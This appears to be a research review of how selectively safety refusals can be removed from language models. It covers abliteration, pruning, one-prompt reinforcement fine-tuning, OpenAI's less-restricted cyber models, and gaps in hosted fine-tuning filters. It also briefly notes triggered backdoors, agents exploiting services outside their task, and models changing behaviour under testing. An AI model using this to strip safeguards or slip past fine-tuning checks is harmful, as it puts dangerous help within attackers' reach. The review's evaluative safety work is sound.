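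Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful answers. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and became more cautious.

The researchers also pruned weights chosen using one type of harm and tested the model on another. They first removed requests that fitted both. Pruning weights chosen using malware still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The same happened for almost every pair of categories.

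Greater caution does not explain this result, because when the researchers also stopped a pruned model from refusing, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful and tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the reverse test, pruning the weights for refusal did not impair the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Refusing a harmful request and answering it therefore depend on largely different weights, and recognising the harm is a separate ability from both.

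The pruning experiments show that the chosen weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are the only weights involved. Pruning also did not erase the underlying information from the models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers, although some had the form of harmful instructions without useful content.

The separation between harmful and ordinary answers seems to come mostly from safety training. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, harmful answers became easier to prune separately from ordinary ones as post-training progressed. Training the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones made the clearest difference. Before that stage, pruning appeared to work mostly because it increased refusals. The separation was also stronger in larger models, so measurements on small models may understate it.

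The researchers also found weights that contribute to emergent misalignment across several subjects, but pruning the weights for harmful answers did not reduce the misalignment. Emergent misalignment may therefore not explain lost refusals, since the two seem to depend on different weights.

### What each picture predicts for selective unlocking

None of these experiments removed refusals for one hazard and reported the effect on each of the others, but they support different predictions about the result of such a test.

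If a model refused all hazards through one signal that carried no information about the category, removing refusals in only one category would be nearly impossible. Weakening the signal would lower refusals in every category, and by similar amounts wherever the original refusal rates were similar. The transfer between categories that Kabir and Tiganj found after fine-tuning fits this prediction, but Hadetskyi and colleagues preserved refusals outside cybersecurity, which does not fit it.

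Fine-tuning on one category also weakened refusals in others, and removing a single direction eliminated Gemma's refusals for both hate speech and crime. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a separate refusal mechanism for every category. If the mechanisms were separate, training on one category would normally remove refusals only in that category.

The evidence best fits the view that a language model recognises different hazards in partly separate ways but refuses them through a largely shared mechanism. Training that simply rewards compliance would tend to weaken the shared mechanism and so reduce refusals across categories. To remove refusals in only one category, training would have to change how the model responds to that hazard while preserving its response to the others. The model seems to contain the information needed to tell the hazards apart, though ordinary fine-tuning may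 not use it.

This picture also predicts that, if closeness between categories inside the model matters, training a model to comply with requests about crime should weaken its refusals for hate speech more than its refusals for medical advice. Kabir and Tiganj's scores were too close to the maximum to show such a difference.

A model could use the same weights to write malware and hate speech and still refuse only one of them, so shared weights alone don't imply that losing refusals in one category will reduce them in others. But the pruned models' greater caution suggests that some of these weights normally suppress refusals. If fine-tuning on one hazard strengthened those weights, refusals could fall in other categories even if each category had its own refusal mechanism. No one has yet tested whether fine-tuning does this.

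## How selective has the removal of refusals been in practice?

Two groups have tried to lower a model's refusals in cybersecurity alone, and both succeeded at least in part. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited the weights of open-weight models and published refusal rates for several other hazards. In their best case, those rates also fell, but much less than the rate for cybersecurity. OpenAI trained a series of its models to refuse less security work. It reports a very large change in cybersecurity but gives no refusal rates for other hazards in its announcements of the first three models.

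### Kimi K2 on two sets of questions

Hadetskyi and colleagues used abliteration, not fine-tuning, on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. They tested the model before and after the edit on a set of their own questions and on 360 harmful requests from three established benchmarks.

| Question set | Domain | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
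| Team's own | Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% | 93 |
| Team's own | Privacy violation | 100% | 44% | 56 |
| Team's own | Illegal goods | 100% | 56% | 44 |
| Team's own | Violence | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| Team's own | Misinformation | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| Team's own | Explicit content | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Established benchmarks | Computer crime | 88% | 51% | 37 |
| Established benchmarks | Misinformation | 98% | 74% | 24 |
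| Established benchmarks | Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% | 14 |
| Established benchmarks | Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| Established benchmarks | Copyright | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Established benchmarks | Other illegal activities | 91% | 85% | 6 |

On the team's own questions, refusals fell by 93 points in the target domain and by an average of 27 points in the other domains. On the established benchmarks, they fell by 37 and 13 points. Refusals fell most in the target domain both times, but selective unlocking strictly requires the other domains to stay near their old level, and they did not. Privacy lost more than half of its refusals, perhaps partly because it overlaps with cybersecurity.

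By comparison, the public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every domain, according to Hadetskyi and colleagues.

The team summarizes the result on its own questions as a 13-fold selectivity ratio but gives no formula for it. In the same sentence, it compares the 7% for cybersecurity with the 44% for privacy, but 44 divided by 7 is only about 6. Dividing the 93-point fall by the remaining 7% gives 13, but that leaves out the other domains. Dividing misinformation's 88% by 7% also gives a figure that rounds to 13, but the sentence doesn't mention misinformation. Under the definition used earlier, the target fall is 3.4 times the average off-target fall on the team's questions and 2.8 times on the benchmarks.

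The off-target rates are also imprecise, because the team's set has only 32 questions in most of the other domains, and some of those are harmless. Every off-target rate in the first half of the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests 16 harmful requests per domain. If so, the 44% for privacy means seven refusals out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 67%.

The team counted refusals by searching the answers for 31 stock phrases. A refusal in unusual words would therefore have counted as compliance.

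### How much of cybersecurity did the edit unlock?

The edited model refused 7% of security requests in one set and 51% in the other. Hadetskyi and colleagues attribute the difference to how distinct cybersecurity is from neighbouring domains in each set, both in the labels and inside the model.

A simpler explanation may be that the team's own test questions were closer than the benchmark questions to the requests it had used to find the refusal direction. The team found that the edited model complied less readily the further a request was from those original requests, and compares this to overfitting, in which a model does well on examples like those used to build it and worse on others. This effect would lower the refusal rate on the team's own questions even if both sets separated the domains equally well.

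The edit may therefore have removed refusals in an area narrower than cybersecurity. The team warns that results could differ in forensics, threat intelligence and defensive work, which its requests did not specifically cover. An evaluator may therefore see the model refuse one malware question and answer another, and a handful of questions may not show which response is typical.

### The same edit on other models

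Kimi K2 was an exception. Hadetskyi and colleagues ran a standard version of the procedure, with the same cybersecurity requests, on 24 open-weight models from ten developers. Averaged over all 24, refusals on the established benchmarks fell by these amounts:

| Domain | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 |
| Computer crime | 15.5 |
| Harassment | 14.0 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 |
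| Illegal activities | 12.3 |
| Copyright | 8.2 |

An edit aimed at cybersecurity weakened refusals about misinformation more than refusals about computer crime. The team suggests that refusals in some domains take less effort to remove. Differences in starting refusal rates probably matter as well.

Kimi K2 was the only model whose refusals fell much further in the target domain than in all the others, though the team also saw a fairly specific effect in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost refusals in every domain, and Mistral-Large hardly changed. However, the team got its Kimi K2 result first and then used the same requests on the other models, some of which might have responded more selectively to requests chosen for them.

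Hadetskyi and colleagues found that a model's size does not predict how strongly it responds to the edit. They name the method of safety training as the best predictor, but their own results include two Qwen3 models that had the same type of safety training and responded very differently. The largest fall in refusal rate was 38.9 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters and 1.4 points for the one with 14 billion. A developer therefore could not safely infer from its training method that its model would resist the edit.

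Resisting this edit also doesn't prove that a model is robust. The team notes that other abliteration tools can remove refusals from models such as Mistral-Large, but across all domains. A general test of ability would not reveal the edit either, since no model lost more than 0.028 on a broad multiple-choice exam scored from 0 to 1.

Cybersecurity may be an unusually easy domain to separate. The team computed a refusal direction for each domain in five other models. The cybersecurity direction had a similarity of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, while the directions for violence and illegal goods had a similarity of 0.94 with each other. Removing refusals about violence while keeping those about illegal goods would presumably be much harder.

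Some evidence comes from another domain, weapons of mass destruction. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite a method called RepIt, which suppresses refusals about these weapons and preserves other refusals in five models of 2 to 5 billion parameters. Unlike fine-tuning, RepIt acts on a model while it runs and does not change its weights.

These results are good evidence that a model can lose some refusals and keep others. They do not show that fine-tuning on examples from one category would leave refusals in the other categories in place, because neither method trains on examples, and Soligo and colleagues had to add a constraint to keep trained behaviour narrow.

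### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI does use training, and it wants the change to be narrow. Its programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity with a photograph of a government-issued document, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes, and then meet fewer obstacles when they use OpenAI's existing models for security work. By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also began to offer its most thoroughly vetted customers separate models with fewer refusals:

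| Model | Announced (2026) | First users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Approved individuals and organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected customers from the same programme |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published software vulnerability. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service declines to write code that exploits it. GPT-5.5 writes such code for verified defenders to use on a test system, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live target.

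Verified defenders who use the general model still cannot get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the most permissive of the three levels, and OpenAI pairs it with stronger verification and closer control of accounts. In June OpenAI released an updated version to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers the specially trained cyber models. Users must prove their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is lawful.

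The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, still has checks that block high-risk assistance, as well as monitoring for actions beyond what the user is allowed to do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the blocks apply particularly to attacks on infrastructure such as power plants and water systems.

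### Changes in the weights and changes around the model

A hosted model may refuse a request because of how the developer trained its weights. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, may also block the exchange, whatever the model would have done. Trusted Access for Cyber at first relaxed mainly the classifiers, whereas the cyber models have different weights.

OpenAI has published figures that help to separate the two. It built an internal test of advanced security requests, such as requests to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a system, and measured how often each model completed them:

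| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without those safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

On these requests, removing the safeguards around Sol raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, and replacing Sol with a model trained to refuse less raised it by another 93 points.

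The classifiers may still be much stricter than the half-point difference suggests. If a classifier would block 90% of the requests but the model already refuses 98% of them, switching the classifier off changes almost nothing. Measuring its effect would require a model that was willing to answer, and OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's usual safeguards. The test consists of requests that Sol almost always declines. On routine defensive work, where Sol is more willing to answer, the classifiers probably account for a larger share of blocked requests.

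The completion rates measure willingness better than skill. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for specialised skills as well as permissiveness, but that model did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed write-ups. GPT-6 Cyber shows a clearer gain in skill, outperforming GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI developed it from, on most security tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse.

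### Refusals outside cybersecurity

If GPT-5.6-Cyber refused every request that it did not complete, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell by about 93 points, the same as for Kimi K2 on the Cracken team's own questions. How far its refusal rate fell for other hazards is unknown. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber give no refusal rates for hate speech, biological weapons or any other hazard outside cybersecurity. At the August launch, OpenAI promised to release a system card, its standard safety report on a model, for GPT-5.6-Cyber later. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a system card for that model.

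The comparison would need little new work. OpenAI's system card for the ordinary GPT-5.5 already reports separate scores for harassment, extremism, hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content. Running the same tests on GPT-5.5-Cyber would show whether training for security work had weakened refusals in any of those categories.

In such a table, a small fall in one category can come from the test questions rather than from a change in the model. When one of the hate scores in the GPT-5.5 card looked low, OpenAI traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its policies.

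OpenAI does report how well GPT-6 Cyber respects a different limit, which is staying within its assigned task. In a test modelled on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model could exploit a service outside that task. Without special safety instructions, it left the service alone in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for the 5.6 version, according to Enter.co. This is a finer kind of selectivity, because whether a technique is acceptable depends on the machine it is used against.

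The result provides no evidence about refusals in other hazard categories, and it may make the model look better than it is. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparations for cyber risks, told reporters that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour.

### Special access for life scientists

OpenAI also makes exceptions in biology. *Safety checks*, its guide for software developers, describes a special access programme for people who need a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences. The guide mentions the programme while explaining how OpenAI screens requests to GPT-5 and later models. Classifiers sort the requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels first receives an error and a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. Approved scientists therefore probably get the same weights as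 other users, with looser screening.

OpenAI also has a specialised model in this field. The table of contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes medicinal chemistry and genomics, and has separate headings for trust-based access, model behaviour and biological safeguards. A specialised model is not necessarily permissive, because a developer can improve a model's chemistry without changing what it refuses.

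Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that Anthropic also releases tools that help defenders find vulnerabilities and secure their code. These tools are comparable to OpenAI's cyber models only if the models behind them refuse less, and Axios gives no refusal rates for them.

### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

Even if OpenAI's cyber models kept all their other refusals, that would be little evidence of what an outsider could do with a few dozen examples. OpenAI controls all of a model's training, can test every hazard category along the way, and can make several attempts. If a new version refuses less in categories where it should still refuse, the company can fix it before release. GPT-5.5-Cyber still left more than four in ten advanced requests uncompleted, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals before OpenAI trained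 its successor.

OpenAI can also tolerate some spillover because it does not rely on the weights alone. If its biological classifiers also cover the cyber models, they could block dangerous answers that the model no longer refuses to give. A customer testing the hosted service would then be measuring the model and the classifiers together, and might find the service more selective than the model alone. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it privately has no such classifiers, so any remaining refusals must come from the weights.

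Attackers who run a model privately have little reason to keep any of its refusals. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

The Cracken team's result is a better guide to what an outsider could do, because the team did not build Kimi K2 and had no access to its original safety training. Its edit removed most of the model's refusals on the team's own security questions and kept most of its refusals on other topics. The edit worked much less well on questions from established benchmarks, and it was not selective on most of the other 23 models. The team also edited the weights directly, while a customer of hosted fine-tuning can only upload data and would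 have to get the same result from examples.

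## How much data does it take, and does the model then give working help?

One training prompt can be enough to make a chat model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. But the studies with the smallest training sets measured only this general loss of refusals, not how much data it takes to confine the loss to one hazard category. Teaching a model something it doesn't know takes far more data, money and expertise than removing its refusals.

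Compliant answers are not always useful. In one test, about a quarter of a fine-tuned model's compliant answers contained no valid harmful content.

### From ten examples to one prompt

In the 2023 experiment described in the Stanford HAI brief, Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to remove refusals broadly. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, also produced models that answered a broad range of harmful requests. The team took this as a sign that fine-tuning had only exposed what the models could already do, without adding new bad behaviour.

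Later work has needed less data. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement fine-tuning, with a single prompt and no example answer, to 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It scored each method by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answered by the share of its ordinary ability that it kept. The average score was 79% after training on the single prompt, 81% after training on a larger set, and 69% for publicly available abliterated copies of the models.

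The most detailed category results come from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. On SORRY-Bench, the share of requests it answered harmfully rose from 13% to 93% after training. The original model gave no harmful answers in 25 of the 44 categories. After training, the rate was 100% in more than half of the categories, and the lowest rate was 60%. The single training prompt can fit only a few of the 44 categories, so almost all of this change happened in categories that the training didn't cover. Russinovich's team saw similar patterns in the other models.

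The difference in data between ten examples and one prompt is smaller than the counts suggest, because example answers and prompts provide different amounts of information. Qi's team gave the models finished answers to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, much of the information about what counts as a successful harmful answer comes from the judge model's scores. Russinovich's team also reports its main results for only one prompt, so it is unclear whether others would work as well.

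In at least one model, Gemma-3-12B, training on the single prompt changed ratings of harm as well as willingness to answer. Its average harmfulness rating for 100 requests, on a scale from 0 to 9, fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests, across the categories, which suggests to the team that the training altered a general notion of harm. By contrast, after reinforcement fine-tuning, Kabir and Tiganj's two models still judged harmful requests much as the originals did, but answered them anyway.

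### No measured minimum for a narrow change

The data requirement for selective unlocking is the size of the smallest training set that greatly reduces refusals in the target category and barely reduces them in others. Qi's team, Russinovich's team, and Kabir and Tiganj do not report this figure, and none of them tried to limit the change to one category.

The small example counts for general removal can't be used to estimate how many examples narrow removal needs, because general removal may need few examples precisely because it is general. Soligo and colleagues found that models reach the general behaviour more easily, and had to add a constraint to obtain the narrow one. It is still not known how much data or how many failed attempts an equivalent constraint would require for refusals.

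Using less data does not make the change narrower. Eight prompts from one category were enough to make Kabir and Tiganj's models comply with a broad range of harmful requests, and one prompt was enough for gpt-oss-20b.

The number of examples needed could also be small. Hadetskyi and colleagues partly confined the change in Kimi K2 without training on any examples, although the edited model complied less readily with security requests unlike the ones the edit was based on. Fine-tuning could have the same limitation and remove refusals in only a small part of the target category. A useful minimum would be enough data to remove refusals across the whole category while leaving those in other categories in place, and these two requirements might call for quite different amounts.

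The answer would also depend on the benchmark. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each category, so one changed answer moves a category's refusal rate by ten percentage points. With so few requests, researchers could not tell a training set that removes 3% of a category's refusals from one that removes none.

The closest example of a small training set having a fairly narrow effect comes from image generators. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts from the sexual-images category. The share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, while the increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. Training on ten prompts had a similar effect.

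The team suggests that a chat model can already produce most kinds of harmful answer once it stops refusing, whereas an image model may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful picture. If so, the effect stayed narrow because the image model lacked abilities, and the result doesn't show whether it would stay narrow in a chat model that has the knowledge but refuses to give it.

### Compliance overstates help

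Most of the figures so far count compliant answers. Kabir and Tiganj also checked how many compliant answers had valid harmful content. They pooled requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and BabyBLUE, a benchmark that grew out of research on jailbroken models that make things up. In the table, the first two columns of figures are percentages of all requests, and the last is a percentage of compliant answers.

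| Model | Version | Complied | Complied with valid content | Valid share of compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 23.6% | 19.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 54.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abliteration | 68.7% | 53.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement fine-tuning | 74.4% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 23.3% | 21.8% | 93.3% |
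| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 30.9% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abliteration | 77.6% | 60.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement fine-tuning | 80.7% | 66.4% | 82.4% |

After reinforcement fine-tuning, Qwen complied with 74.4% of the requests, up 51 points from the original model, and gave valid harmful content for 56.2%, up 36 points. About a quarter of its compliant answers were therefore no real help.

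The valid share of compliant answers was lowest for Llama after supervised fine-tuning. Compliance rose by 23 points but valid answers rose by only 9, so more than half of the additional compliant answers were not valid. This was also the model that lost nearly all of its ability at school mathematics, and the same damage probably made its harmful answers worse.

The invalid answers do not seem to come from the habit of claiming to do things they cannot do, which both models picked up in reinforcement fine-tuning. The extra round of training that reduced this habit did not raise the share of valid answers, which fell from 75.5% to 74.0% in Qwen and from 82.4% to 80.6% in Llama.

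The danger may be lower than the valid answers suggest, because the check covers only the text and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. The results also pool all the requests, so they don't show whether answers about malware are valid more often than answers about chemistry. That difference could matter a lot for selective unlocking, because a model may know one hazardous subject well and another hardly at all.

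Benchmark scores also suggest that a model can stop refusing without giving useful help. After training on one prompt, gpt-oss-20b gave successful harmful answers to between 91% and 96% of requests on four benchmarks, but to only 46% on StrongREJECT, which was designed to keep empty answers from counting as successful jailbreaks. The abliterated copy scored at least 96% on three benchmarks and 18% on StrongREJECT. The benchmarks also use different questions, so stricter scoring may not explain the whole gap.

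The copy that Russinovich's team trained on the larger set of prompts scored lower than the one-prompt copy on the other four benchmarks, but it reached 61% on StrongREJECT. More data may improve the content of harmful answers even when it doesn't increase compliance. This is one comparison in one model, and the difference could have other causes.

### Adding ability to gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's best training methods. One additional stage of reinforcement fine-tuning was enough to bring the refusal rate close to 0% while leaving the model's general ability intact.

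To make the model better at biology, the team assembled specialist training data and trained the model to search the web. The original model had refused many questions on only one of the four internal biology tests, the one with long written answers, so the loss of refusals can explain little of the change on the other three. The team attributes most of the overall improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the web search. Much of the extra ability therefore came from looking up information that did not have to be stored in the model's weights.

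The resulting model beat o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, by one point on one of the four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with web search. It remained below the level of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

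Cybersecurity tests give a cleaner measure of what training can add, because gpt-oss had never refused a request in them before this training. The team trained it on 264 hacking exercises from student and other competitions. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack requires several linked steps, o3 and both versions of gpt-oss failed every attempt without hints. Other methods added at most four percentage points.

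In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and rarely because it lacked security knowledge. A few hundred exercises in one field are unlikely to fix such general weaknesses.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

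OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This biases the comparison towards finding that OpenAI's model adds danger. But the comparison may also understate the danger. The team concedes that its training data were fairly small and its tools simple, and that further pretraining on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable.

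The study's bigger limitation is the age of its model, which dates from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A newer model with better general skills might gain much more from the same training, or might not need it.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A correct answer helps only someone who can act on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,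 with their safety classifiers turned off.

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

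Other results show signs of some benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. The team afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, in which models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

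The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The study puts the gain at 4.16 times, which appears to be an odds ratio, since 17% is between three and four times 5%. The exception was a long-answer virology test, on which novices with and without model access scored about the same.

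The contrast suggests that written tests overstate what a novice can do in the lab, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were beginners, the models date from mid-2025, and better tools or more practice with models could change the outcome. However, the trial also made the work easier by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

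The participants also used the developers' own models, not fine-tuned copies. A copy without refusals might help more if the original refused some questions, or less if the fine-tuning made it less accurate.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can limit what an attacker gains from lost refusals by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried two filters on the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of all documents. The milder one passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

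The filtered models withstood an attack that used more than 24,000 scientific documents, about 300 million tokens, which shows how different adding knowledge is from removing refusals. Even ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid safeguards added in post-training, but it gave the filtered models none of the knowledge they lacked.

O'Brien and colleagues do not regard this as a large amount of training in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The documents they used and the accompanying tests cost the original makers over $200,000, and the documents are fairly harmless substitutes for the knowledge an attacker would want.

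Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. In other research the team cites, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer and sometimes left them easier to manipulate. A model can write an insult or attempt a harmful task without special knowledge, but it cannot state a technical fact it never learned. Filtering could therefore make the loss of refusals less dangerous in biology while doing little about hate speech.

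Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when a user supplied it. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The evidence is also limited because the team measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions. They did not train the models to hold conversations, so the experiment could not test refusals. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear loss of ability in biology from filtering data for gpt-oss, but their filtering halved some datasets, which is a much weaker measure than removing nearly everything on a subject.

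To remove nearly all the unwanted text from the training data, a developer must first identify it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling text accurately at a very large scale as the critical difficulty. It explores an alternative in which training concentrates the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters, which the developer can later delete.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of each document. Models trained this way could still recognise the filtered subject, and they responded better to later training to refuse requests about it. Filtering out whole documents made such refusal training less effective. However, the finer filter does not allow precise, separate control over several filtered subjects, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to treat hazards differently.

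The durability of filtering is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines O'Brien's models and argues that a model that lacks the filtered information is not necessarily hard to retrain.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression, which pushes the model away from learning the unwanted subject during pretraining. Suppression alone made a small model harder to fine-tune on medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. Combining suppression with filtering did so too, with less loss of general performance. The largest models in these experiments had about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models or for knowledge that is actually hazardous.

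## Which hazards do the checks on fine-tuned models cover?

The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe for fine-tuned models mostly concern hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Neither company lists a category for chemical weapons, biological weapons or malware. OpenAI monitors requests to its newer models for suspicious biology and chemistry, but customers can train only its older models on example answers.

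*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three current ways a company that hosts fine-tuning can detect an attack: filtering the training data, evaluating the finished model, and moderating requests and answers once the model is in use.

### The training data

Microsoft screens a customer's data before training starts. The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, lists four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the data contain any of these above a set severity, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

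OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes no screening of the training data, though the company may still do some. The guide requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Qi and colleagues needed ten harmful examples to remove refusals broadly, so the minimum would not rule out an attack that small.

A data filter detects only the categories it was built to detect. Microsoft's four categories are violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so its filter would probably miss examples of exploit code that contain none of these. Even a filter with more categories could miss an attack, since Qi's team also obtained broadly compliant models from examples that moderation tools did not flag. Data for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain no harmful answers, so a filter can check only the requests.

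*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes an attack that is harder to detect, in which the training data look completely harmless and the fine-tuned model behaves well until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows. Plain examples of harmful answers in one hazard category should be easier to detect, provided the company screens for that category.

### The finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft both test the model again after fine-tuning and block it if it fails. OpenAI uses 13 categories and Microsoft uses four, which the table groups by subject.

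| Subject | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment | Hate and fairness |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors | Sexual content |
| Self-harm | Instructions; intent | Self-harm |
| Violence | Violence | Violence |
| Crime | Illicit acts | None |
| Sensitive data | Sensitive; highly sensitive | None |
| Other policy violations | Advice; propaganda | None |
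| Chemical weapons, biological weapons or malware | None by name | None by name |

Requests for malware or a chemical weapon would presumably fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers advice or instructions for committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". The violence category covers text that depicts death, violence or injury, which instructions for making a toxin need not do. Some of the other definitions are vague. For instance, OpenAI defines "advice" as advice or guidance that violates its policies, so an outsider can't tell what it includes.

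Most of these categories suit text that is harmful to read, such as threats or praise for self-harm. A working exploit is harmful because of what someone can do with it, and it may look much like ordinary code. Unlike recognising an insult, recognising a dangerous answer in chemistry or security often takes technical knowledge.

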